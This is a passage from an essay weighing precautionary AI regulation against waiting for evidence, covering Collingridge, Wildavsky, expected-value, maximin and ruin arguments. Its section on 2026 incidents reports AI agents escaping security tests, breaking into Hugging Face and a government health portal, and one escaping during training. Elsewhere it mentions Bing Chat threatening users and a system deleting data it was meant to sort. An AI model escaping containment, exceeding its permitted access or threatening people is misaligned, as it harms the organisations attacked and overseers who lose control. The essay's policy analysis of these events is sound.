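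Falling case numbers can also mislead. When Pei and colleagues simulated the lifting of restrictions, confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks even though the virus had already begun to spread faster. Officials who waited for cases to rise would have responded late, and each further week of delay would have led to about 32,000 more deaths by July.

Acting earlier is not always better. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* considers measures that people will accept only once and for a short time. If the aim is to minimise total infections, such a measure should begin near the peak, because an epidemic that authorities suppress too soon rebounds when they stop. Similarly, if AI companies would tolerate only one six-month pause, using it years before the dangerous systems exist might waste it, unless somebody used the time to develop safeguards. The paper adds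 that waiting can be worthwhile when it lets people learn more, but that a fast epidemic leaves effectively no time for this.

The formula also stops working when the harm has few people or systems left to reach. A thousand infections that double every three days would reach a population of 60 million in about 48 days, after which further delay could make little difference. The formula applies only to harms that spread or copy themselves, such as a pathogen or self-replicating malware. The damage from a single attack on a power grid gets worse once hospitals run out of fuel, but it does not double every few days. The rapid doubling of some measure of AI capability does not show that damage would double at the same rate, so advocates need an estimate of how the harm itself would grow.

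### Collingridge and Wildavsky

Acting before the first harm avoids all four delays, but it means acting with less knowledge. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the problems it will cause. By the time those problems are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust thrown up from untarred roads. The commission could not have regulated for congestion, suburbs or air pollution, and by the time these were obvious, cities depended on the car.

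Politicians tend to quote the second half of the dilemma. According to Inside Story, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in July 2026 that the country had to set its terms for AI now because it could not reopen negotiations after companies had built whatever they wanted. That is a sound argument about data centres, which are hard to move. But the first half is equally relevant, because a government that sets its terms too early may legislate against the wrong problem.

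In terms of the lag comparison, Collingridge's point is that *L* grows as a technology spreads. A regulator can withdraw a model in a week if a thousand people use it for amusement, but not if hospitals use it to calculate doses. His remedy was to keep decisions correctable by choosing technologies whose failures show up quickly and do little harm, and by not depending on any that would be hard to give up. This suggests that both sides could agree on a policy of keeping working alternatives, since a hospital that has one can respond quickly to problems, including ones nobody foresaw.

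In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people become safer mainly through trial and error, by making small mistakes and correcting them. Requiring proof of safety before any trial prevents the mistakes, but it also prevents the learning and blocks inventions that would have saved lives. He observed that nobody could act at all if they first had to know how things would turn out. He also pointed out that benefits and dangers usually come from the same source. A vaccine that protects millions may harm a few, so refusing it also harms people, although they are harder to identify.

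Wildavsky was answering critics such as the philosopher Robert Goodin, who had argued that trial and error was poorly suited to nuclear power. Goodin required that errors be small and that people be able to recognise and correct them promptly. The second condition is close to requiring that *L* be less than *T*. Wildavsky replied that nobody knows beforehand which errors will be large, so a policy of preventing all large errors becomes a policy of preventing everything.

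That reply is a strong argument against a general ban on AI but a weaker one against rules for particular experiments. Nobody needs a complete forecast of AI's effects to see that a test of hacking skills could go wrong if the model reaches the internet. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where a danger was likely and well understood. He would have considered a novel catastrophe neither likely nor well understood, and would have wanted general resources that could meet any surprise. Events have partly supported him. Mengesha and colleagues report that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not allow for a virus that spreads before symptoms appear. But general resources help only people who survive the surprise, so his argument assumes that civilisation is not very fragile.

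### Rules that produce evidence

The dilemma has returned in the debate on AI as a dispute over evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". Independent experts wrote the report with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

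Some researchers and politicians respond by setting a high standard of proof. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that any approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit themselves heavily.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are familiar, easy to measure and convenient for companies to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it arose, so other researchers could not learn from it. Past success can also lead people to underestimate a risk. The space shuttle Challenger had flown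 nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have often asked for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. This history is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, and Casper and colleagues note that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. But the history does not show that the evidence on AI is good enough to act on, because a self-interested request for more evidence can still be right.

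Casper and colleagues mainly propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation limits how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a list of ingredients on the label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance may be a reason to postpone substantive regulation. But it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation reduces that ignorance. They list fifteen such measures, including a register of the most powerful models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory.

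Critics might say that these rules are burdensome. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. That answer is less convincing for smaller developers, because registering a model costs very little but an independent assessment does not. Critics might also say that these rules lead to stricter ones. The paper's reply, which is convincing, is that if the reports persuade a legislature to go further, the evidence will have served its purpose.

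Bommasani and colleagues moved towards the same position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), an article in Science. They argue that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, for instance by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more and protecting outside researchers who look for faults. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends "evidence-generating policy" for the same reason, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks governments to set up reporting by the leading developers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about substantive rules, and it depends partly on how much value waiting has in a decision calculation.

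Rules that generate evidence shorten the time it takes to notice a harm and find its cause, and they can make small accidents more useful as warnings. They do not speed up a government that has the evidence but cannot agree on what to do. They also do not help against a catastrophe that is already irreversible when it first becomes visible, unless tests reveal the danger beforehand.

### The incidents of 2026

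In July 2026 AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other incidents came to light in the following months. The dates show how long each step took. The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

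| Incident | When it happened | When people learned of it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | By 31 August, Anthropic had halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| OpenAI agents access an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned of it 84 days later | California's lawsuit of 16 November cites incidents on Australian government websites |
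| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | States wrote to OpenAI on 4 August; OpenAI announced a training pause on 18 August; California sued on 16 November |
| An OpenAI agent escapes during training | 20 September | OpenAI noticed within minutes and reported it by 25 September | Staff stopped the run two hours later; OpenAI then announced a wider pause |

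In the Hugging Face case, the recorded activity ended a week before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. A multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) to the company cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had failed to notice the activity for a week. There was also an earlier chance to notice, since independent investigators later found signs of the agents' interest in the site from weeks before the attack, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026).

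The cause was also hard to find. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that his staff soon realised the attacker was no ordinary human, because so many attempts were happening at once. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report of his talk, they then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material, and the company had to switch to an open model. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, had so many records that it used other AI agents to read them, and some of the activity had never been recorded, as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) explains.

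On an optimistic reading, the events of 2026 show AI companies learning from small mistakes. Hugging Face found that the attackers had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and, according to its statement *Path to Astra* (2026), also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It had taken more than a week to notice the July attack, but it noticed the September escape within minutes. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks. Anthropic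 also paused some of its work. The companies took these steps before anyone suffered a disaster, and without a new law.

One reason for pessimism is that a foreign government did not learn for 84 days that an AI agent had entered one of its health portals. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report, says that AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 of those incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegations, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. The complaint also says that the September run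 continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the escape, because nothing stopped it automatically.

The official response was slower than the companies'. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* records that a coalition of 15 states had demanded answers from OpenAI by early August. California opened a formal investigation in September and sued 130 days after the attack's first recorded activity. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and published an independent report, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has. In mid-November, Congress was still debating a bill to require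 independent security audits.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If he is right, regulators could have written a rule on isolating such tests before the attack and prevented it, and Collingridge's dilemma was not much of an obstacle. But Bonta is suing OpenAI, which gives him an incentive to call the harm foreseeable. His claim would be more persuasive if regulators had proposed such a rule in 2025.

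The incidents undermine the strongest version of premise 4, on which AI would give no usable warning before a catastrophe, because they were warnings and companies used them. But they don't show whether such warnings would come in time, since none of these harms was becoming irreversible. We can use them to estimate *L*, but they provide almost no evidence about *T*. A company took 11 days to identify its own agents and a state took four months to reach court. Those responses would be fast enough for a harm that builds up over years, but far too slow for one that doubles every three days.

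They also provide little evidence of what companies would do if they had more to lose by pausing. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume, and the September escape happened about three weeks after it restarted its largest run. Exame reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI near zero. His company's experience does not refute his estimate, since a contained break-in is far less severe than extinction, but it does not support it either.

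### Ozone and the millennium bug

Governments have sometimes acted on a warning before most of the harm occurred. Campaigners for an AI treaty, including PauseAI, often cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol, an agreement to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and 28 months later governments agreed in the protocol to halve CFC production. Later amendments phased out CFCs almost entirely.

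The ozone hole also shows how a warning can go unnoticed. An American satellite had recorded the same low readings, but the software that processed its data marked them as probable errors. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who point out that scientists went looking for damage only because somebody had predicted it. The prediction was useful even before any government acted on it, because scientists knew from it what to measure.

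Governments signed the Montreal Protocol after ozone damage was visible, but before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole and before most of the skin cancers the treaty was meant to prevent. This was 13 years after the first prediction of ozone loss, which was fast enough because the loss is slow. In a 2009 simulation, a world that never regulated CFCs lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. A 13-year response would be of little use against most of the sudden AI disasters that advocates of early action fear, though it might be adequate for a gradual one.

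The ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop and sell substitutes. A few companies also build the most powerful AI models, which would help a regulator. But AI has no harmless substitute, and governments want it for their armed forces. An advocate can cite the ozone treaty as proof that countries will act on a scientific warning, but it is much weaker evidence that they would give up something they consider vital.

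The millennium bug, or Y2K, is a case of repair before failure. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and correcting the fault, and when the date came very little went wrong. One exception was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The staff did not discover the error for several months, even though the date and the cause were known in advance.

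People still disagree about whether the money was well spent. Countries such as Italy and South Korea did much less than the United States or Britain and also had few failures. The danger may have been exaggerated, or those countries may have depended less on old computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. As with Jonas's alarmists, we can't tell from the quiet New Year alone who is right. The comparison between countries is better evidence, and it suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary.

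Y2K was also a much easier problem than AI. Everyone knew the deadline, and engineers could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody can run a comparable test on a model that does not exist yet. But some of the harm that advocates fear would come through existing weaknesses in hospital, water and power systems. Engineers can look for those weaknesses now and repair them without forecasting when a dangerous model will arrive.

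## Choose a decision rule for uncertain catastrophe

Two ministers can agree that a month without electricity would kill a great many people and still disagree about AI. One wants to restrict models that could help someone attack the grid, while the other wants better models sooner so that engineers can find the grid's weaknesses first. Knowing that society is fragile doesn't settle their disagreement, because fragility is only about how much harm a given shock would do. They also need to know how likely the shock is, how much each policy would reduce the danger, and what downsides each policy would have. Fragility doesn't always favour caution either, since a badly designed remedy can also break a fragile society.

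Even with all those figures, the ministers would need a rule for turning them into a decision. Bostrom used expected value in his arithmetic about future lives, and Jonas's preference for the prophecy of doom resembles a rule called maximin. Other writers have proposed rules for ruin and for irreversible harm. These rules can lead to different decisions from the same figures, so it helps to try them all on one example.

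### Expected value and the price of waiting

The expected value of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. The rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value. A 1 per cent chance of losing a thousand lives then counts the same as the certain loss of ten.

Suppose AI will cause a loss *L* with probability *p* if nobody prevents it. Prevention costs *C* and cuts the expected loss by a fraction *r*. Let *C* = 1, *L* = 1,000, *r* = 0.5 and *p* = 1 per cent. If one unit is a thousandth of a year's world output, the loss is a year's output. Acting now prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 and costs 1, so it is much better than never acting.

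But opponents of early regulation rarely propose never acting. They propose waiting for a warning. Let *w* be the chance that, if the danger is real, a warning arrives in time for prevention to work as well as it would now. The expected costs are then:

- Acting now: *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*
- Waiting: *pw*[*C* + (1 − *r*)*L*] + *p*(1 − *w*)*L*

A government that waits pays for prevention only if a warning comes, but it bears the whole loss if the danger is real and no warning comes in time. Acting now is better if

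*p*·*r*·*L*·(1 − *w*) > *C*·(1 − *p*·*w*).

The left side is the expected harm that only early action would prevent, and the right side is the expected saving from waiting. If *w* is 50 per cent, acting now has an expected cost of 6 and waiting has one of about 7.5. If *w* is 90 per cent, waiting costs only about 5.5 and becomes the better choice. The value of *w* at which the two are equal depends heavily on *p*:

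| Probability of the loss, *p* | Expected harm prevented by acting now | Waiting is better if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 60% |
| 1% | 5 | 80% |
| 10% | 50 | 98% |

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, an engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) advises governments to watch closely and react fast rather than regulate for speculative harms, but accepts rules against failures that have a credible technical basis. In the example, following this advice means assuming that *w* is high. If *p* is 1 per cent, it is the better choice only if a usable warning would come at least four times in five. The advice is more than optimism, because the engineer also wants governments to invest in the technical capacity to detect harm, which would raise *w*.

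The fraction *r* matters as much as *p*. If a law would cut the danger by only a tenth and *p* is 1 per cent, acting now prevents an expected loss of 1, which just covers its cost even if no warning would ever come. Advocates of a law therefore need evidence both that it would work and that the danger is real.

The example leaves out false alarms. Suppose a harmless technology would still set off a warning 30 per cent of the time. A government that waits would sometimes pay for prevention it didn't need. With *p* at 0.3 per cent, waiting would be better only if *w* exceeded 53 per cent, rather than 33 per cent.

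Today's case for acting may also be a false alarm. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) recalls popular predictions that nuclear war, pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation or global warming would destroy civilisation. None has done so. The essay grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs a separate assessment. The record is a reason to lower *p*, but not by much. If each of the five dangers had carried an independent 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving them all would still have been 59 per cent (0.9^5). At least two of the dangers, nuclear war and global warming, also remain.

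The example also leaves out lost benefits. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that it may be better to find a cure for cancer a bit later than to risk everyone's death. He is right if those are the alternatives and the risk is substantial, but *C* should include the people who would die of cancer in the meantime. If delayed medicines and slower growth raised *C* from 1 to 3, then with *p* at 1 per cent, waiting would be better at any *w* above 40 per cent instead of 80 per cent.

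Finally, the policy itself could do harm. Acting now has a net expected benefit of 4 compared with never acting. A 0.4 per cent chance that the policy causes an equally large disaster, such as a war over enforcement, would cancel that benefit.

Expected value is a defensible rule when people can at least roughly estimate the probabilities and compare the losses on one scale. It works best for choices that recur many times, because good and bad luck then even out. An insurer can recover its loss on one house by insuring many others, but humanity has no other civilisations over which to average its results. Some people therefore want a rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcome.

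### Maximin

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't use probabilities, which is attractive when nobody knows them. Tokson (2024), a law professor, recommends it for AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He reports a widely held view among scholars of regulation that precaution can be right when a new technology has uncertain costs and benefits and carries a more than trivial risk of catastrophe.

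Maximin would be absurd as a rule for every decision. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city if taking it meant a flight, because the plane might crash. John Rawls, who built maximin into his theory of justice, thought it reasonable only when the probabilities are largely unknowable, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options risk outcomes they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy in 2006 and added that the outcomes must be realistic.

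For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Comfortable, healthy people might care little about faster progress, but someone with an untreatable disease might care about it more than anything else.

Another, less familiar difficulty with maximin is that it gives no weight to making a disaster less likely. In the worked example, suppose prevention halves the chance of the disaster but not its size. The worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 without prevention and 1,001 with it, because the money spent on prevention adds to the loss, so maximin favours doing nothing. If prevention instead halves the size of the disaster, the worst outcome with it is a loss of 501, and maximin favours prevention, even though prevention has the same expected value in both cases.

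Tokson writes that regulation is the better option if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. This view is reasonable, but it does not follow from maximin, because most AI laws would make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. An advocate who relies on maximin needs a measure that rules out the worst outcome or makes it less severe.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, use "ruin" to mean a loss like that of a gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the table. Even a small chance of ruin becomes a near certainty if people keep taking it. If the chance is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.999^1,000, or 37 per cent. In their example of a one in ten thousand chance, the chance of survival falls to 37 per cent after ten thousand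 exposures.

Taleb and his co-authors also argue from the size of the loss. They add up destruction over time, so they treat ruin, which is permanent, as infinite harm. Any nonzero probability of infinite harm outweighs every finite benefit, so they conclude that cost-benefit analysis is no longer useful. They would require whoever proposes the risky activity to show with near certainty that it is safe.

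Taleb and his co-authors also argue that less reliable climate models are a reason for more caution, because they leave more room for extreme outcomes, including ruin. People who distrust the models often conclude instead that governments should hold back. Someone who hears that nobody can forecast AI can reply as Taleb and his co-authors do.

This rule applies only to harm that is irreversible and able to spread through the whole system. Fragility alone does not trigger it. Taleb and his co-authors define fragility in terms of disproportionate harm, as this argument does: a fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. Nearly everything is fragile by that standard, including a coffee cup. Taleb and his co-authors would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management, because an accident stays local, but would severely limit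 genetically modified crops, which they expect to spread beyond anyone's control.

Taleb and his co-authors accept that some risks are practically zero, so their rule justifies limits on genetically modified crops only if the risk is genuine. The Parrott Lab, a plant science group at the University of Georgia, describes the feared scenario: modified genes move into other crops, the result becomes so popular that farmers everywhere plant it, and a new disease then destroys the world's food. The lab says this ignores biological realities. If it is right, the rule gives no reason for the limits. We can't use the mathematics of ruin to determine whether a risk is genuine, either for crops or for AI.

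The 37 per cent figure also assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent a year but shrank by 1 per cent of its value every year, as people learned to manage the danger, the chance of surviving for ever would be about 90 per cent. If the risk stays constant, a one-year pause removes only one exposure out of a thousand and raises the chance of survival by less than 0.05 percentage points. The ruin argument therefore supports safety research or lasting rules much more strongly than it supports a pause during which nothing else changes.

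A rule that forbids every risk of ruin is most defensible when ruin is a real possibility, the exposure will recur and a safe alternative exists. A gambler can leave the casino, but humanity would still face pandemics and nuclear weapons without advanced AI, which might help against some of those dangers. The rule is of little use when every option carries some risk of ruin.

### Buying the option to act later

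In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposed two more moderate principles. Under the first, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The idea comes from finance, where an investor can pay a small sum now for the right to buy a share at a fixed price in future. For AI, the option might consist of a register of powerful models, trained inspectors and a tested way of withdrawing a model from use.

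In the worked example, an option is a cheap way of raising *w*. Suppose it costs 0.1 and raises *w* from 20 to 50 per cent. The table gives the expected benefit of each policy compared with never acting:

| Policy | *p* = 0.3% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.5 | 4 |
| Wait without the option | 0.3 | 1 |
| Buy the option and wait | 0.65 | 2.4 |

The option is the best choice if the danger is fairly unlikely, but acting now is still better if *p* is 1 per cent. Buying an option therefore makes most sense for a government that doubts the danger but won't dismiss it. The option is worth much less against a harm that comes without warning, because the government would have no chance to use it.

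His other principle is to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gave three grounds for it. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians may delay without good reason when they would have to pay for precautions now but the benefits would come much later. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning they cannot assign probabilities at all.

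The arguments about people and politicians apply only if both are too complacent. If they are panicking instead, the same reasoning would favour a slower response. Supporters of early AI rules mostly think people and politicians are complacent, while several critics think they are panicking.

### Remedies that are also risks

Sunstein is also one of the best-known critics of precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepted weak versions of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of decisive evidence is no excuse for refusing to regulate. He criticised the strong version, which forbids any activity that might do serious harm until somebody proves it safe. Regulation might also do serious harm. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator who keeps a drug off the market may leave patients to die. Applied consistently, the strong principle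 forbids both the activity and the ban on it, so it gives no guidance.

The philosopher Neil Manson made a related argument in 2002 about a principle that requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A familiar reply is that some other god might punish those believers, so the wager recommends incompatible beliefs. In the same way, it is far-fetched but possible that a treaty to prevent catastrophic warming would wreck the economy and lead to nuclear war, so the principle would both require and forbid the treaty.

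One reply is to demand more than bare possibility. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic would exclude Manson's story about the treaty. Daniel Steel, another philosopher who has defended precaution, requires that a remedy pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If a vague causal story is enough to condemn the activity, one is also enough to condemn the remedy.

This reply works well for modest AI laws, because it is hard to think of a realistic way in which, for example, a register of large models could bring down civilisation. It works less well for a worldwide ban that states enforce by attacking one another's data centres, because that could realistically start a nuclear war. So the objection is strongest against the most drastic proposals, and their supporters have to compare two catastrophic risks instead of citing only one.

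### The comparison with COVID-19

In September 2026 several critics compared warnings about AI with the response to COVID-19. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the threats from AI. He notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, had both recently said something similar. Khan pointed out that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. Lind thinks regulation should address AI's different uses in medicine, commerce and defence rather than treat it as a single technology.

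That is sensible advice for a faulty medical product, and the threat of prosecution can deter carelessness before anyone is hurt. It is less convincing for a catastrophe because, as Manheim argued, firms bear only part of the losses they cause. Bengio adds that their lawyers are good at finding loopholes. Punishing harm afterwards also works only if the first harm is small enough to survive.

Townhall's *Enough of This Neurosis* (2026), a column in an American conservative outlet, extends the comparison with COVID-19. The columnist recalls closed schools, closed businesses and people confined to their homes, and claims that the overreaction did far more lasting damage than the virus. That claim is hard to defend given the pandemic's death toll, although people have no agreed scale for comparing lost schooling with lost lives. The columnist also suspects AI companies of asking for regulation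 to keep out competitors, and says they could slow down on their own if they really wanted to. Some did pause briefly that summer. Protection from competitors is still a possible downside of regulation, and it belongs in *C*.

Roger Bate makes the argument most carefully in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*. He is sympathetic to worries about AI but doubts that modern institutions can handle them. During the pandemic, he writes, governments justified extreme measures with worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing and let emergency rules harden into long-term policy. Officials who have claimed that much authority have a lot to lose by admitting a mistake. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has a similar fear about AI. In an interview that Schlott describes in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, he said he was "terrified" of legislators acting out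 of fear to regulate something they don't understand, though he agreed that AI needs regulation.

Bate's argument applies to the terms for cost and policy harm, and a government that left them out would overestimate the case for acting. But the pandemic is better evidence against badly limited powers than against preparing early. Governments improvised lockdowns within weeks, after the virus had spread, because they had few better measures ready. If rushed emergency rules are the problem, governments have a reason to write the rules earlier, when legislators have time to add limits and an expiry date. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit even though Parliament passed it in days, and most of its temporary powers lapsed.

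### Very small chances of very large losses

Any rule that multiplies probability by loss can let a very unlikely danger outweigh everything else. In the worked example, a loss of 1,000 makes prevention worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.2 per cent, even when no warning would come. If the loss were a trillion, a probability of one in 500 billion would be enough to justify prevention. Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with an unarmed mugger who promises the philosopher Pascal an enormous magical reward in exchange for his wallet. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can increase the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

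Treating ruin as infinitely bad makes the problem worse, because any option with some chance of ruin then has an infinite expected loss. If AI had a one in a trillion chance of ending humanity and regulating AI had a one in a quadrillion chance of doing so, the calculation couldn't rank the two. A government could instead choose whichever option has the smallest chance of ruin and consider costs only to break ties. But it would then have to spend everything it had on even the tiniest reduction in that chance.

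Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but people can divide a large risk into pieces that each fall below it. Suppose a regulator ignores any risk below one in a million, and each of a thousand training runs has an independent one in two million chance of causing a catastrophe. The regulator would ignore every run, although together they carry a risk of about 0.05 per cent. The threshold therefore has to apply to the whole activity, and regulators must decide what counts as one activity. A decision rule can also put an upper limit on how bad any outcome counts as being, which keeps tiny probabilities of enormous losses from dominating the calculation but implies that beyond some point additional deaths hardly matter.

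None of these remedies is fully satisfactory, but many advocates of AI regulation don't need one, because they don't think the probability is tiny. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable". At 10 per cent, the worked example favours acting now unless *w* is above 98 per cent, even if the loss is not astronomical. The article objects that journalists accept such claims because they come from people who build AI, without asking where the numbers come from.

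### Probabilities without a track record

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, that published probabilities of extinction by AI should not guide policy. Forecasters can estimate a risk from the frequency of similar events, derive it from a well-tested theory or rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI and that no suitable theory exists, so the published probabilities are personal judgements that look more precise than they are. They also appealed to a principle of liberal government, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

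Tokson replies that regulators have never had to wait for exact odds, and that they have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification using estimates that were partly guesswork. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater. He thinks the principle about freedom would invalidate a huge number of existing laws if legislators took it seriously. He accepts that regulation could still be wrong if its likely costs exceeded the likely harm, and claims only that uncertainty by itself should not prevent it.

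He says that most AI experts in one survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something equally bad. That slightly overstates the result. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave an answer that high, depending on how the question was worded. Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing how to forecast its effects, and people who work on a technology may overestimate its power.

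Tokson tries to show that the estimates have some basis by dividing extinction into stages and looking for evidence on each. Computers already outperform people in many narrow fields, which bears on whether AI will surpass people generally. Existing systems sometimes pursue goals their makers did not intend, such as one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. People have driven many less capable species to extinction. A forecaster can estimate a probability for each stage and multiply the results.

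The method is reasonable, but the answer varies greatly with the probabilities assigned to the stages. Probabilities of 50, 10 and 5 per cent give 0.25 per cent, while 90, 50 and 50 per cent give 22.5 per cent, ninety times as much. With the other figures from the worked example, someone who accepts the lower estimate should wait if *w* is above 20 per cent, and someone who accepts the higher one should act now unless *w* is above 99 per cent. Tokson's evidence does not clearly exclude either set of numbers. He has shown that the estimates are not arbitrary, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they are too imprecise to settle the policy.

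A government that declines to estimate the probability still acts as if it had an estimate, however. If *w* is 50 per cent, acting now is better whenever *p* is above 0.4 per cent, so a government that waits is behaving as if the risk were lower than that. Bengio argues that, because the stakes are so high, anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people. Both positions are judgements about which mistake would be worse, and data about AI cannot fully settle that.

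The objection about liberty is strongest when it takes account of how much liberty a law removes. Reasonable people can reject an estimate of a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and their disagreement is a good reason not to imprison programmers or monitor everyone's computer. It is a much weaker reason not to require a few very large companies to report accidents, because that restricts them only slightly and also helps with ordinary harms that nobody disputes. Supporters of stricter measures need stronger evidence, and describing a larger catastrophe doesn't provide it.

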